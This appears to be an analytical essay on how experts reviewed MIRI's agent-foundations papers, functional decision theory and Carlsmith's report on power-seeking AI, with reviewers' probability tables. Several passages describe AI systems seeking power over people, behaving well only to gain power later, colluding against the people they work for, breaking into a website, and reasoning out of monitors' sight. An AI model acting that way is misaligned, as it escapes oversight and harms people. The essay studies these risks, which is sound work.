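MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months, all in agent foundations. Four were about *logical uncertainty*, or how confident to be in a mathematical statement that would take too long to check. The fifth covered how a program can reason about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff to learn what further hires would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, by then one of its technical advisers, might have helped write.

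Open Philanthropy had four advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), and two of them read each of the four written papers. It also recruited eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Two outsiders read each paper, except for one on theorem proving, for which Open Philanthropy found only one suitable person. That makes seven reviews from eight reviewers, and Open Philanthropy doesn't explain the difference. No outsider saw the remaining result, logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its research mattered.

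Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, decided in advance which questions each group would answer. He wanted the outside reviewers to say whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and how much they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. He wanted the advisers to say how far each result advanced MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of that agenda, and to what extent more work of the same kind would reduce the risk from AI.

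The advisers knew far more about the subject than the outsiders did, but they may have been biased in judging relevance. All four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the grant. That paper set out a rival programme based on machine learning.

### A program that checks its own replacement

The theorem-proving paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is about software that can rewrite itself. Suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file. Before installing a new version of itself, it requires a proof that the new version will obey the rule. The new version will require the same of its successor, so the system has to trust proofs made in its own logic. Gödel showed that a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the system cannot simply use that logic to prove that such proofs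 are reliable.

Fallenstein and Kumar got round this by assuming that a finite number of "inaccessible cardinals" exist, infinite sets so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove there are any. A version that has to approve *n* generations of successors assumes *n* of them. If *n* are enough to prove a statement inside a copy of the logic, then assuming *n* + 1 is enough to conclude that the statement is true. Each generation uses up one of these assumptions, so the designer can make the chain of trust any finite length. The two researchers built software that proves such trust theorems automatically in HOL, an established system for checking proofs by computer.

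The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) was impressed by Fallenstein and Kumar's project. The reviewer estimated that "about 20 people in the world" had the background to begin such a project immediately, because few people are good enough at both mathematical logic and serious programming. Someone with that background could finish the programming in well under a year, but planning the project took some real conceptual leaps. The reviewer also noticed a gap that non-experts might miss. Fallenstein and Kumar had described a proof system inside HOL but apparently had not built a working checker for it there, which self-updating software would need.

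The two advisers whose reviews of this paper are public liked it less. One thought it about as promising as other safety research. The other called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was "really unexcited" about it as safety research because they expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs. Both said they were poorly qualified to judge its technical merit. A funder who read only the outside review might have increased MIRI's budget, while one who read only the second adviser's might have cut it. Both opinions could be right, since a paper can be a rare technical achievement and still address a problem that never comes up.

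### The probability of a digit

No one can calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, so a sensible person would put the probability that it is 7 at about 10%. But the definition of π determines the digit, and standard probability theory requires a probability of 0 or 1 for any claim that your assumptions logically prove or disprove. *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, tries to allow answers like 10% while keeping basic rules, such as that the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1.

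No program can give perfectly consistent probabilities to every statement of arithmetic. The paper therefore gives an algorithm whose estimates approach consistent ones the longer it runs. The paper also sets a requirement for endless lists in which each statement implies the next, such as "some number below *n* breaks this rule" for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The algorithm's estimate for the *n*th statement at the *n*th stage of its run must approach a fixed value as *n* grows.

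The two outside reviewers found no mistakes but were not much impressed. The first asked why anyone should care about this particular requirement and pointed out that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially. This reviewer also doubted that a user who stopped the algorithm early could tell how far its estimate was from the final one, and, after glancing at a few other MIRI papers, concluded, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities." The second reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier algorithms did not.

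Soares, then MIRI's director, agreed that examples were missing but disagreed with the criticism about speed. The best existing theories of ideal reasoning describe procedures that no computer can carry out, so for him "doubly exponential" mainly meant that this one could run, "which is progress". The reviewer wanted something that could help a real decision-maker, while Soares wanted a theory of what good reasoning is. An outsider can point out that a paper wouldn't help a real decision-maker, but the funder still has to decide whether a theory of good reasoning is worth paying for.

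Yudkowsky had warned Open Philanthropy not to treat difficulty as a sign of value, but difficulty cannot explain the lukewarm response here. The first reviewer left the question about difficulty blank, and the second said they could not judge it. The reviewers doubted the choice of definitions, and MIRI considered choosing good definitions its strength.

### Learning from late answers

The third publicly reviewed paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, did worst. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a program that predicts other programs' outputs may have to wait much longer, because some programs take a very long time to finish. Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor asked whether a predictor can still match the best of a group of forecasters when these delays grow without limit.

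In general it can't, and one reviewer gave a simple reason. If the *n*th answer takes about *eⁿ* steps to arrive, a predictor has received only about 14 answers after a million steps. The paper has a subtler example, in which someone tosses a fair coin and the result is the right answer for a whole run of predictions. The predictor gets none of those answers until the run ends, and the runs keep getting longer. The best forecast is always 50%. But a standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better past scores, can become almost certain of heads just before another fair toss, because after a long enough run of heads the forecaster that always predicts heads has the best score. The paper's own algorithm avoids this error, provided that one of its forecasters already makes the best possible predictions.

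The first outside reviewer thought an expert could replicate the results in "a couple of weeks", with perhaps another month or two to write a correct proof. The second thought any competent graduate student could derive them in "a day or two". These estimates differ by roughly a factor of ten, and by more if you allow for the expert's greater experience. Either would disappoint a funder. Soares did not contest either estimate. He agreed that the algorithm was "pretty easy to come up with" and said he agreed with almost all of the second review.

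The first reviewer also found gaps in the proof of the main theorem. One step used a bound that holds only for a number fixed in advance, but the number in the proof was random. For example, a random total might have at most a 5% chance of reaching 100, but it is certain to reach whatever value it turns out to have. Taylor's clarifications answered two of the other objections, and Soares's published reply does not mention this one. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired and suggested how.

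Outsiders can give this kind of help without having any view on AI risk, but the reviewers could be wrong even within their own discipline. The second reviewer believed that no earlier paper had dealt with unbounded delays. The first listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback and said that the results of at least two held when delays were unbounded. A funder who had hired only the second reviewer would have thought the problem was new. The first reviewer asked why the paper did not simply use the standard weighting method, and Soares replied that the coin example was meant to show why that method fails.

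Open Philanthropy concluded that, apart from the theorem-proving paper, the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared all the work it had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. That widely repeated comparison came from its discussion with the advisers, not from the outside academics. Vadim Kosoy's paper was the only one whose reviews were not made public, and they were very mixed.

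### Scoring the forecasts

Beckstead had asked Soares to forecast the verdicts before the papers went out. For the outside reviews, Soares gave probabilities of "bad", "meh" and "good". The Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts by adding up the squared differences between each probability and the result, which is 1 for the actual verdict and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and giving each verdict one chance in three scores 0.67.

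| Paper | Soares's forecast (bad / meh / good) | Verdict, as coded | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | Meh | 0.24 |
| Online learning | 35% / 57% / 8% | Bad | 0.75 |
| Theorem proving | 25% / 65% / 10% | Good | 1.30 |
| Average | | | 0.76 |

We, not Soares or Open Philanthropy, coded the reviews, and our choices affect the result a lot. If we count the online-learning reviews as "meh", the average falls to 0.62, slightly better than a uniform guess. If we instead count the inductive-coherence reviews as "bad", it rises to 1.03. Three papers are too few to show whether Soares is a good forecaster. Most of the error comes from one paper, which reviewers liked more than he expected.

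In his written predictions, he expected most reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* to say that it was fairly well written and correct, but that they could not tell how difficult it was or what it was for, which is close to what they wrote. He also correctly predicted that someone would say the online-learning paper ignored the subject's standard simplifications. But he would have been "quite surprised" if anyone called its result incorrect, and one reviewer said its validity could not be established.

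Soares was most wrong about the theorem-proving paper. He expected most reviewers not to understand it, and thought it left out the AI motivation entirely. But the outside reviewer understood it in detail and named self-updating software as the motivation.

### What a "meh" is worth

MIRI warned beforehand that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Open Philanthropy reported this warning along with the reviewers' verdicts. If the warning was right, a lukewarm review is almost no evidence about whether MIRI had made progress.

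Beckstead's question could not test that, because he asked for only one forecast. A funder needs two, one for the case where the research has made real progress and one for the case where it hasn't. Suppose that Soares's numbers for *Inductive Coherence* describe the first case, and that a sceptic supplies invented numbers for the second:

| Verdict | If there was progress | If there was none | Likelihood ratio | A donor who started at 50% |
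|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Meh | 60% | 55% | 1.1 | 52% |
| Good | 20% | 5% | 4 | 80% |

With these numbers, a donor learns almost nothing from a "meh", as MIRI said. But an organisation that expects a "meh" either way must still accept that a good or bad verdict should change people's minds, and Open Philanthropy got one of each. The good verdict was on a paper that the advisers thought no more relevant than usual, and Soares largely agreed with the critics of the paper that got the bad one.

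The comments were also much more useful than the grades. A donor could look into the gap in the proof, the missed literature and the question of why anyone should want this particular kind of consistency. Any of these could have raised or lowered the donor's opinion of the work, even if MIRI had predicted the overall grade perfectly.

### Which papers MIRI sent

Soares told Open Philanthropy that he saw the inductive-coherence and online-learning papers as two halves of one result. The first describes a way to respect logical relationships between statements, and the second a way to learn from statistical patterns. MIRI had found that the simplest way to do each interfered with the other, and this conflict was what interested it. Soares thought that someone like Scott Aaronson, a leading theoretical computer scientist, would be at least a little excited to see both papers together. But the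 published outside reviews cover each paper separately, so they don't evaluate the combined result that MIRI thought it had sent.

Another paper never reached the reviewers. It solved the "grain of truth" problem, which comes up when two players learn to predict each other. Each player starts with a set of theories about the other, and learning can fail unless that set contains the truth. Because the other player is also reasoning about the first, the set has to contain players who reason about the set itself. MIRI's solution used a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. When any definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the device answers at random.

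Soares gave this paper at least a 40% chance of a good verdict from outsiders, higher than for any paper they did review. He later said that Open Philanthropy had left it out because it did not meet other criteria. One of those criteria may have been the rule about conflicts of interest, since Christiano had co-written the original paper on reflective oracles.

Soon after the reviews came out, Gregory Lewis, the advocate of deferring to experts, publicly raised this with Soares. Lewis thought the comparison with a graduate student was somewhat unfair, given how Open Philanthropy had chosen the papers. But he found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing. Christiano and Dewey had both worked with MIRI before, Dewey had spent 100 hours on the evaluation, and qualified outsiders had read the work. If MIRI still could not make its case, Lewis thought the most likely explanation was that the research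 was not very good or was aimed at the wrong problems. He also couldn't see why MIRI, when its technical quality was in doubt, had not sent the papers that academics would admire most.

Soares answered that he had misunderstood what the papers were for. When he gave the online-learning paper an 8% chance of a good verdict, he meant to warn Beckstead that it was poor evidence about MIRI's ability. He thought Open Philanthropy had taken him to mean only that outsiders would judge the paper badly. Open Philanthropy then gave weight to the advisers' reviews of that paper. In hindsight, he might have sent the grain-of-truth paper and Andrew Critch's paper extending Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length. He also blamed himself for the trouble with Dewey. Halfway through the process, Dewey had written down what he thought MIRI believed, and Soares discovered that much of what he had told Dewey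 had not come across.

Soares's account is believable, since the written forecasts support it, but it only partly answers Lewis. It explains why the outsiders saw unimpressive papers, but not why Dewey, who had a background in the subject, remained unpersuaded after 100 hours. Funders can still learn from the misunderstanding that reviewers will waste much less time if they first write a summary that the researchers accept as fair. Outsiders can then disagree without anyone telling them that they missed the point.

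### Half a million dollars

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for the following year. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. The reviews and the advisers' doubts were the main reason it didn't give the larger amount, but they had less influence on its decision to give a grant at all.

Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI did not depend on the papers. It credited MIRI with writing at length about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and with bringing talented people into the field. It valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches. It also hoped that MIRI's new machine learning programme would produce better work. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

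Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its own verdict. It noticed that Christiano, who had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. He may have understood the work better, or people who like this sort of problem may spend longer on it. With four advisers, Open Philanthropy could not tell which explanation was right, but it gave the first some weight.

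MIRI described the reviews as "generally negative" and most of the criticism as reasonable. But it was still more confident than the reviewers that the two weaker papers were steps in the right direction, because it had already built something better on them.

### Logical induction

That was the fifth result, which no outsider had reviewed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) combined the two abilities that had seemed to conflict. Its algorithm treats mathematical statements as shares that pay $1 if true, and prices them so that no fast trader with limited risk can make unlimited profits.

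Two examples show why this one condition covers both papers. Suppose two statements cannot both be true, but the market prices each at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and will owe at most $1 when the truth comes out, a certain profit of at least 20 cents. If the market kept making such mistakes, the trader could keep profiting forever, so the prices must come to be consistent with logic. Now suppose a tenth of the distant digits of π are 7, but the market keeps charging 30 cents for the claim that the next one is 7. A trader who sells that claim every time gains 20 cents on average, so the prices must also come to match statistical patterns, even before anyone can prove anything about the digits.

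The algorithm also learns to hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues published a shorter version a year later, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

This result tests a prediction by the second reviewer of the online-learning paper, who did not believe that its methods and results "would lead to significant future work". By MIRI's account, they already had. The reviewer was right that the paper was easy and unimpressive, but wrong about what it would lead to. That supports Yudkowsky's claim that reviewers can undervalue simple ideas, although the evidence that the paper mattered comes from MIRI itself.

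### One very positive review

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before and about half of MIRI's budget. A year earlier, Open Philanthropy had planned to wait two years before reassessing MIRI in depth. It changed its mind largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had a reputation as an outstanding machine learning researcher, which at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers thought was deserved. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had by then made several others in the field.

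Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research after weighing its advisers' opinions, and it did not claim that the review had settled the matter. But it thought there was now a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder who makes risky bets can reasonably act on that, and may value one enthusiast whose judgement it trusts more than five people who find the work acceptable.

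But a favourable opinion means less when someone has been looking for one. If any qualified reader has a 10% chance of loving a result with no lasting value, the chance that at least one of ten readers will love it is 65%. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people of this standing it had approached, so a donor cannot tell how surprising it was to find an admirer. The reviewer may also have been partly an insider, since Open Philanthropy's description of them began with their interest in AI safety.

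Open Philanthropy published its reasoning for the smaller grant but not for the larger one. When a philosopher of science asked for it, Open Philanthropy said it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or arguments. She objected that it should have used a panel, and that even a second reader might have noticed a bias or a blind spot. Others defended Open Philanthropy, arguing that a committee tends to reject unusual ideas that are hard to explain. That is a fair defence of acting on one reader's opinion, but not of keeping the reasons secret, since Open Philanthropy had published reviews in 2016 without naming the reviewers.

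Lewis had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation would not be more favourable. He lost, and the money went to MIRI at Shulman's request. Lewis took his loss as evidence that MIRI was doing better than he had thought. By his own principles he was right to defer to the evaluation, but it still contained a good deal of doubt.

### What became of agent foundations

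MIRI itself later gave up on the programme. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI still promised to support various kinds of technical research alongside its new campaign to halt AI development. Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant. It praised the team's work but said AI had advanced so quickly that Soares and Yudkowsky doubted this kind of research could produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

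Some of the team continued the research independently. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, asked readers to fund his work through monthly donations. His main question was when an AI that can modify itself will keep the properties that make it safe, which is the problem behind the theorem-proving paper. Demski, a co-author of *Inductive Coherence*, also argued from his experience at MIRI for letting more people see the work. He thought MIRI's habit of secrecy had cut researchers off from useful feedback and slowed them down considerably, and he hoped to work more openly.

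Researchers elsewhere have admired the mathematics, particularly that in the two papers Soares later wished he had sent. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a long theoretical work led from Google, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call reflective oracles "a landmark mathematical construction" and use them to describe idealised agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. When such an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, it can reason that the copy will do whatever it does, and so cooperate in games where both would defect under standard game theory. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) uses the same oracles to study a predictor given data that is only partly regular. If every second digit repeats the one before and the rest follow no rule, the predictor still learns to predict the repeated ones.

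Later work also draws on Critch's paper. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, describes a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Löb's theorem implies that two such programs will cooperate with each other. Critch showed that this can also work when the programs search only for proofs up to a certain length, and Levine poses the question of how long that has to be as an open problem. Part of the problem is to prove that a specific logical system meets a condition that Critch's theorem needs. Levine also presents logical induction as a precise way for an agent to update its confidence while it is still looking for a proof.

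Soares was probably right that outsiders would have thought better of a different selection of papers. The 2016 reviewers might have rated MIRI's ability more highly if they had read the grain-of-truth paper. But later researchers' admiration for the work does not show that it makes AI safer. Meulemans and colleagues want to understand how agents learn from one another, and Levine warns that programs able to read each other's code could also collude against the people they work for.

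The advisers' judgement of relevance has held up better than anything else in the review. They agreed strongly that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten of those years have passed, and the most capable systems are deep neural networks. Levine says that current safety practice relies on reading the text a model writes while it reasons. Investigators used such text to find out how AI agents had broken into the website Hugging Face in July 2026. None of that work uses logical induction or a self-trusting theorem prover. One adviser described what happened well in 2016, writing that people would probably have to build systems "trained to reason well" and establish their reliability by experiment.

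The people who made this judgement shared the field's main assumption about the danger but disagreed with MIRI about what to do. Nobody asked the outside academics for such a judgement, so they could hardly have made it. Their reviews would have looked much the same if AI had developed in a completely different way.

Soares had not expected advanced AI to be built out of logic either. He thought he differed from the advisers mainly in being more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first, and more pessimistic about making any AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. His hope has failed so far, since deep learning advanced without a theory. Whether his pessimism was justified is still an open question. Levine reports that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, which would deprive safety researchers of the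 text they now depend on.

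## Philosophers and economists as reviewers of arguments about AI

The academics who read MIRI's papers in 2016 checked proofs and definitions, but nobody asked them whether the work would make AI safer. Other people have reviewed arguments more closely related to that question, which concern how an intelligent agent should make decisions, whether AI systems will seize power, and what AI could do to economic growth. Some studied the arguments for a long time and published their reasons, so we can see whether close study led them to agree.

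### A theory for agents that others can predict

Functional decision theory (FDT) is MIRI's proposal for how an agent should choose when others can predict what it will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set it out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle, shows how it works. You face a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both.

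Under causal decision theory, which many philosophers accept, you should do whatever will cause the best result. Nothing you do now can change what is in the closed box, so you should take both boxes and be $1,000 better off whatever it contains. But people who reason like this leave with $11,000 on average, while people who take only the closed box leave with $990,000. Under FDT, you consider what would happen if your decision procedure gave a different answer. The predictor worked out what your procedure would recommend, so if your procedure recommended taking only the closed box, the million would probably be there. Under FDT, you should therefore take only that box.

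The main rival to causal decision theory, evidential decision theory, also recommends taking one box, because doing so is good evidence that you are about to be rich. But its recommendations are strange in other cases. Suppose smoking is harmless, but some people are born with a lesion that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, because wanting to smoke is evidence that you have the lesion. FDT permits smoking, because the lesion does not depend on your decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators that both happen to be pink. Both must give the same answer to a sum, but the second would still be pink if the first had been green.

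### The referee's report

Daniel Dewey blamed philosophers' lack of interest in MIRI's decision theory on social dynamics and poor communication. An account by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, gives some support to the explanation of poor communication. Schwarz published most of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* in December 2018. He had recommended that they revise the paper heavily and resubmit it, but the editors rejected it because it had already been through one round of revisions.

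Schwarz separated his reasons for rejecting functional decision theory (FDT) from his reasons for not publishing the paper. Journal papers rarely convince him, so he did not count his disagreement against this one. He thought it made a significant point but was unclear, neglected earlier work and did not support its main claims. For example, it did not mention two similar theories, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. It also said that a theorem about causal decision theory could easily be adapted to FDT, although FDT seems to violate the theorem's first conditions.

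His most serious objection was that FDT relies on impossible suppositions. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so if it recommends two boxes, it can no more recommend one than 7 can be even. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. Applying FDT requires working out what would be in the closed box if the function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general method for this and that it was an open problem.

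Schwarz also disagreed about what counts as a rational choice. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you will never face blackmail again. According to FDT, you should not pay, because a blackmailer who could predict your refusal would probably have left you alone. Schwarz thought you would be "insane" not to pay, since the blackmail has already happened. But he admitted that neither side could prove its case from premises the other accepted. A defender of FDT replied that the person facing the blackmail might be only a hypothetical version of you, inside the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz said he understood the idea but didn't see an argument for it.

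Schwarz's report shows what a specialist can contribute without settling the dispute. Any competent philosopher can check whether a paper overlooks earlier theories or misapplies a theorem, and the answer does not depend on whether they would pay the blackmailer. Schwarz thought a few more rounds of major revisions could probably have made the paper publishable. He denied that the editors had rejected it because its authors were outsiders, and pointed out that leading philosophy journals reject more than 95% of submissions.

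### Burning for a hundred dollars

William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) after Carl Shulman suggested it as a quick way to find out why academics and the rationalist community saw FDT so differently. Shulman had earlier helped Paul Christiano criticise Yudkowsky's views on AI takeoff. MacAskill is a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, so he was an outsider to MIRI's theory but familiar to its supporters.

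In MacAskill's main example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. Long ago, a predictor simulated your choice and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see the bomb, and a note says she predicted you would take the right box. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box and burn. He thought that under any acceptable theory, you should choose the best outcome when you know exactly what each choice will bring.

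Abram Demski, then a MIRI researcher, replied that a decision should be judged by how well it does across all the situations the predictor might have created. A person who always takes the left box saves $100 almost every time and burns to death once in 10²⁴ cases. Judged in advance, that is worth it for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶. MacAskill judged the choice as someone who has already seen the bomb would. The exchange made their disagreement much clearer but did not resolve it.

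MacAskill also doubted that FDT always gave the answer its supporters wanted in Newcomb's problem. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at your nationality. The predictor has not run your decision procedure, so on the most natural reading FDT tells you to take both boxes. Yet the reason for taking only one seems just as strong as in the usual version of the problem. MacAskill reported Demski's suggestion that supporters could accept this result, but thought the theory would then lose much of its appeal.

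### Publication without conversion

In May 2020, the *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an article about FDT by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. According to its abstract, *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives new counterexamples to both established theories and argues that FDT solves them. Publication in a leading journal is good evidence that FDT was worth professional philosophers' attention and that a MIRI author could get past referees. It is much weaker evidence that the theory is true because, as Schwarz explained, referees approve papers they disagree with.

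In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), the philosopher Kocurek argued that Schwarz's problem of impossible suppositions arises only if an agent is certain which decision procedure it uses. Most people aren't certain, so they can ask what would happen if they used a different procedure without supposing anything impossible. Schwarz had suggested something similar in the blog post that introduced his report. An AI that can read its own code may face the harder version of the problem. Kocurek thought this version was also solvable, but he left open which solution was best.

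Kocurek is a causal decision theorist and still rejects the answers that functional decision theory (FDT) gives. He shows that an outsider can improve a theory without believing it. A donor who counted only the experts who came to accept the theory would miss this contribution.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a hostile essay from June 2026, claims that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. Its author first counted one supporter, Levinstein, but then learned that he does not accept the theory either. This is one critic's impression rather than a survey, and a reader replied that many accomplished philosophers now work at AI companies and that a significant share of them accept some version of FDT. Still, specialists have discussed the theory in public for eight years, so unfamiliarity no longer explains most of their doubts.

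Who is right about the bomb case may not matter for AI safety. MacAskill distinguished a theory of rational choice from advice about what kind of agent to build. He thought the advice would be messy and depend on what the agent was likely to encounter. Schwarz would build an agent that follows causal decision theory but cares about other people, since it would cooperate in many of the cases that motivate FDT. Decision theorists can examine both proposals, but they have no special knowledge of the situations that future AI systems will face.

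### Six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's argument about AI catastrophe gave reviewers more specific claims to judge. Open Philanthropy, his employer, sent a 2021 draft of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) to insiders, philosophers and others. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power over people would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. Carlsmith argued from six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

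1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that do what their makers want than to build misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in ways that do great damage, which means at least $1 trillion worth.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
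6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The reviewers filled in a questionnaire about what they found unclear or unpersuasive and how probable they considered each premise. Twelve of them allowed Open Philanthropy to publish their answers. An academic economist who studies AI also reviewed the draft but did not want the review published in this form.

Deciding who was an insider takes some judgement. Soares led MIRI, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Nanda and Garfinkel also worked on AI risk or shared the field's main assumptions. Levinstein had written with Soares, and Aschenbrenner later joined OpenAI's safety team, so both are borderline. One anonymous reviewer was a software engineer on an AI research team, and the other was an academic computer scientist. The table gives their answers in percent:

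| Reviewer | Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Insider | 85 | – | 95* | – | – | – | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | Insider | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | Insider | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Nanda | Insider | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Garfinkel | Insider | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Levinstein | Borderline | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
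| Aschenbrenner | Borderline | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Software engineer | Unclear | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Tarsney | Outsider | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | Outsider | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Computer scientist | Outsider | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | under 1 | under 0.1† | under 0.001 |
| Thorstad | Outsider | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
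| *Carlsmith* | *Author* | *65* | *80* | *40* | *65* | *40* | *95* | *5* |

\* Soares assumed only the first premise when answering this, and gave 95% for everything that follows.
† This reviewer may have misunderstood the premise.

The median overall estimate is 30% among the five clear insiders and 2% among everyone else. If the two borderline reviewers and the engineer count as insiders, the medians become about 10% and 1%. Neither pair of medians is a good estimate of what insiders or outsiders believe in general, because there were so few reviewers and Open Philanthropy did not choose them at random.

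The clear insiders and the others differed more about whether alignment would be hard (75% against 45%) and whether AI would disempower everyone (72% against 50%) than about the first premise (medians of 65% and 75%), which does not explain the gap. A professor's training helps least with the two premises on which they differed more, because these require guesses about machines that did not exist.

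Differences within each group were at least as large. Garfinkel and Kokotajlo were both insiders, but the products of their six answers differ by a factor of about 108. Premise 3 contributes a factor of 5, premise 5 a factor of 3.2 and premise 1 a factor of 2.6, and the other three premises account for the rest. Thorstad and Tarsney are both philosophers, yet their overall estimates differ by a factor of 175,000, almost all of it from premises 3 and 5.

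David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave the first premise a probability of only 10%. That now looks too low, since most current forecasts for transformative AI fall well before 2070. Garfinkel's 30% and Aschenbrenner's 25% also look too low, and the anonymous computer scientist was almost certain that such systems would be possible, so being an insider did not reliably help reviewers judge this premise.

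### What a careful review changed

The most useful disagreements came with examples. Ben Garfinkel's answers to the questionnaire, in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, describe an AI system whose trainers punish anything close to violence. They also want it to avoid fire exits, but its training environment has only one, so in a new building it walks through other fire exits while still refusing to hurt anyone. This system is misaligned but does not seek power, so failing to teach an AI exactly what people want need not lead to a takeover.

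Carlsmith found the example useful. He conceded that it might be better to ask directly whether an AI would seek power than to ask first whether its goals were slightly wrong. He also agreed that training systems to avoid power-seeking might work, and called this one of his main sources of optimism. But he worried that trainers could reward a system that was behaving well only to gain power later. The two men still disagreed, but now about how well training would carry over to more capable systems, which researchers can at least partly test.

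They also discovered that they meant different things by "planning". Garfinkel meant a way of improving a system's behaviour through simulated experience, while Carlsmith meant working out what to do in a particular situation. Although Garfinkel was an insider who had already read earlier drafts, the misunderstanding came to light only when Carlsmith replied. Garfinkel also said that the discussion of why people might use systems they knew to be misaligned had changed his views more than any other section.

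Some reviewers objected to how Carlsmith divided the question. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report's reasoning but thought its 5% estimate was far too low. He worried about the *multi-stage fallacy*, in which people split a claim into many steps and give each one a cautious probability without properly assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, but six at 95% give 74%, so a little too much caution at every step can greatly lower the result. Soares thought that survival, not catastrophe, depended on many things going right.

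Kokotajlo's numbers show the effect of such a disagreement. His six answers multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Some of the gap may come from routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out. A funder who collected only the six answers would have reported a much lower estimate than Kokotajlo's own.

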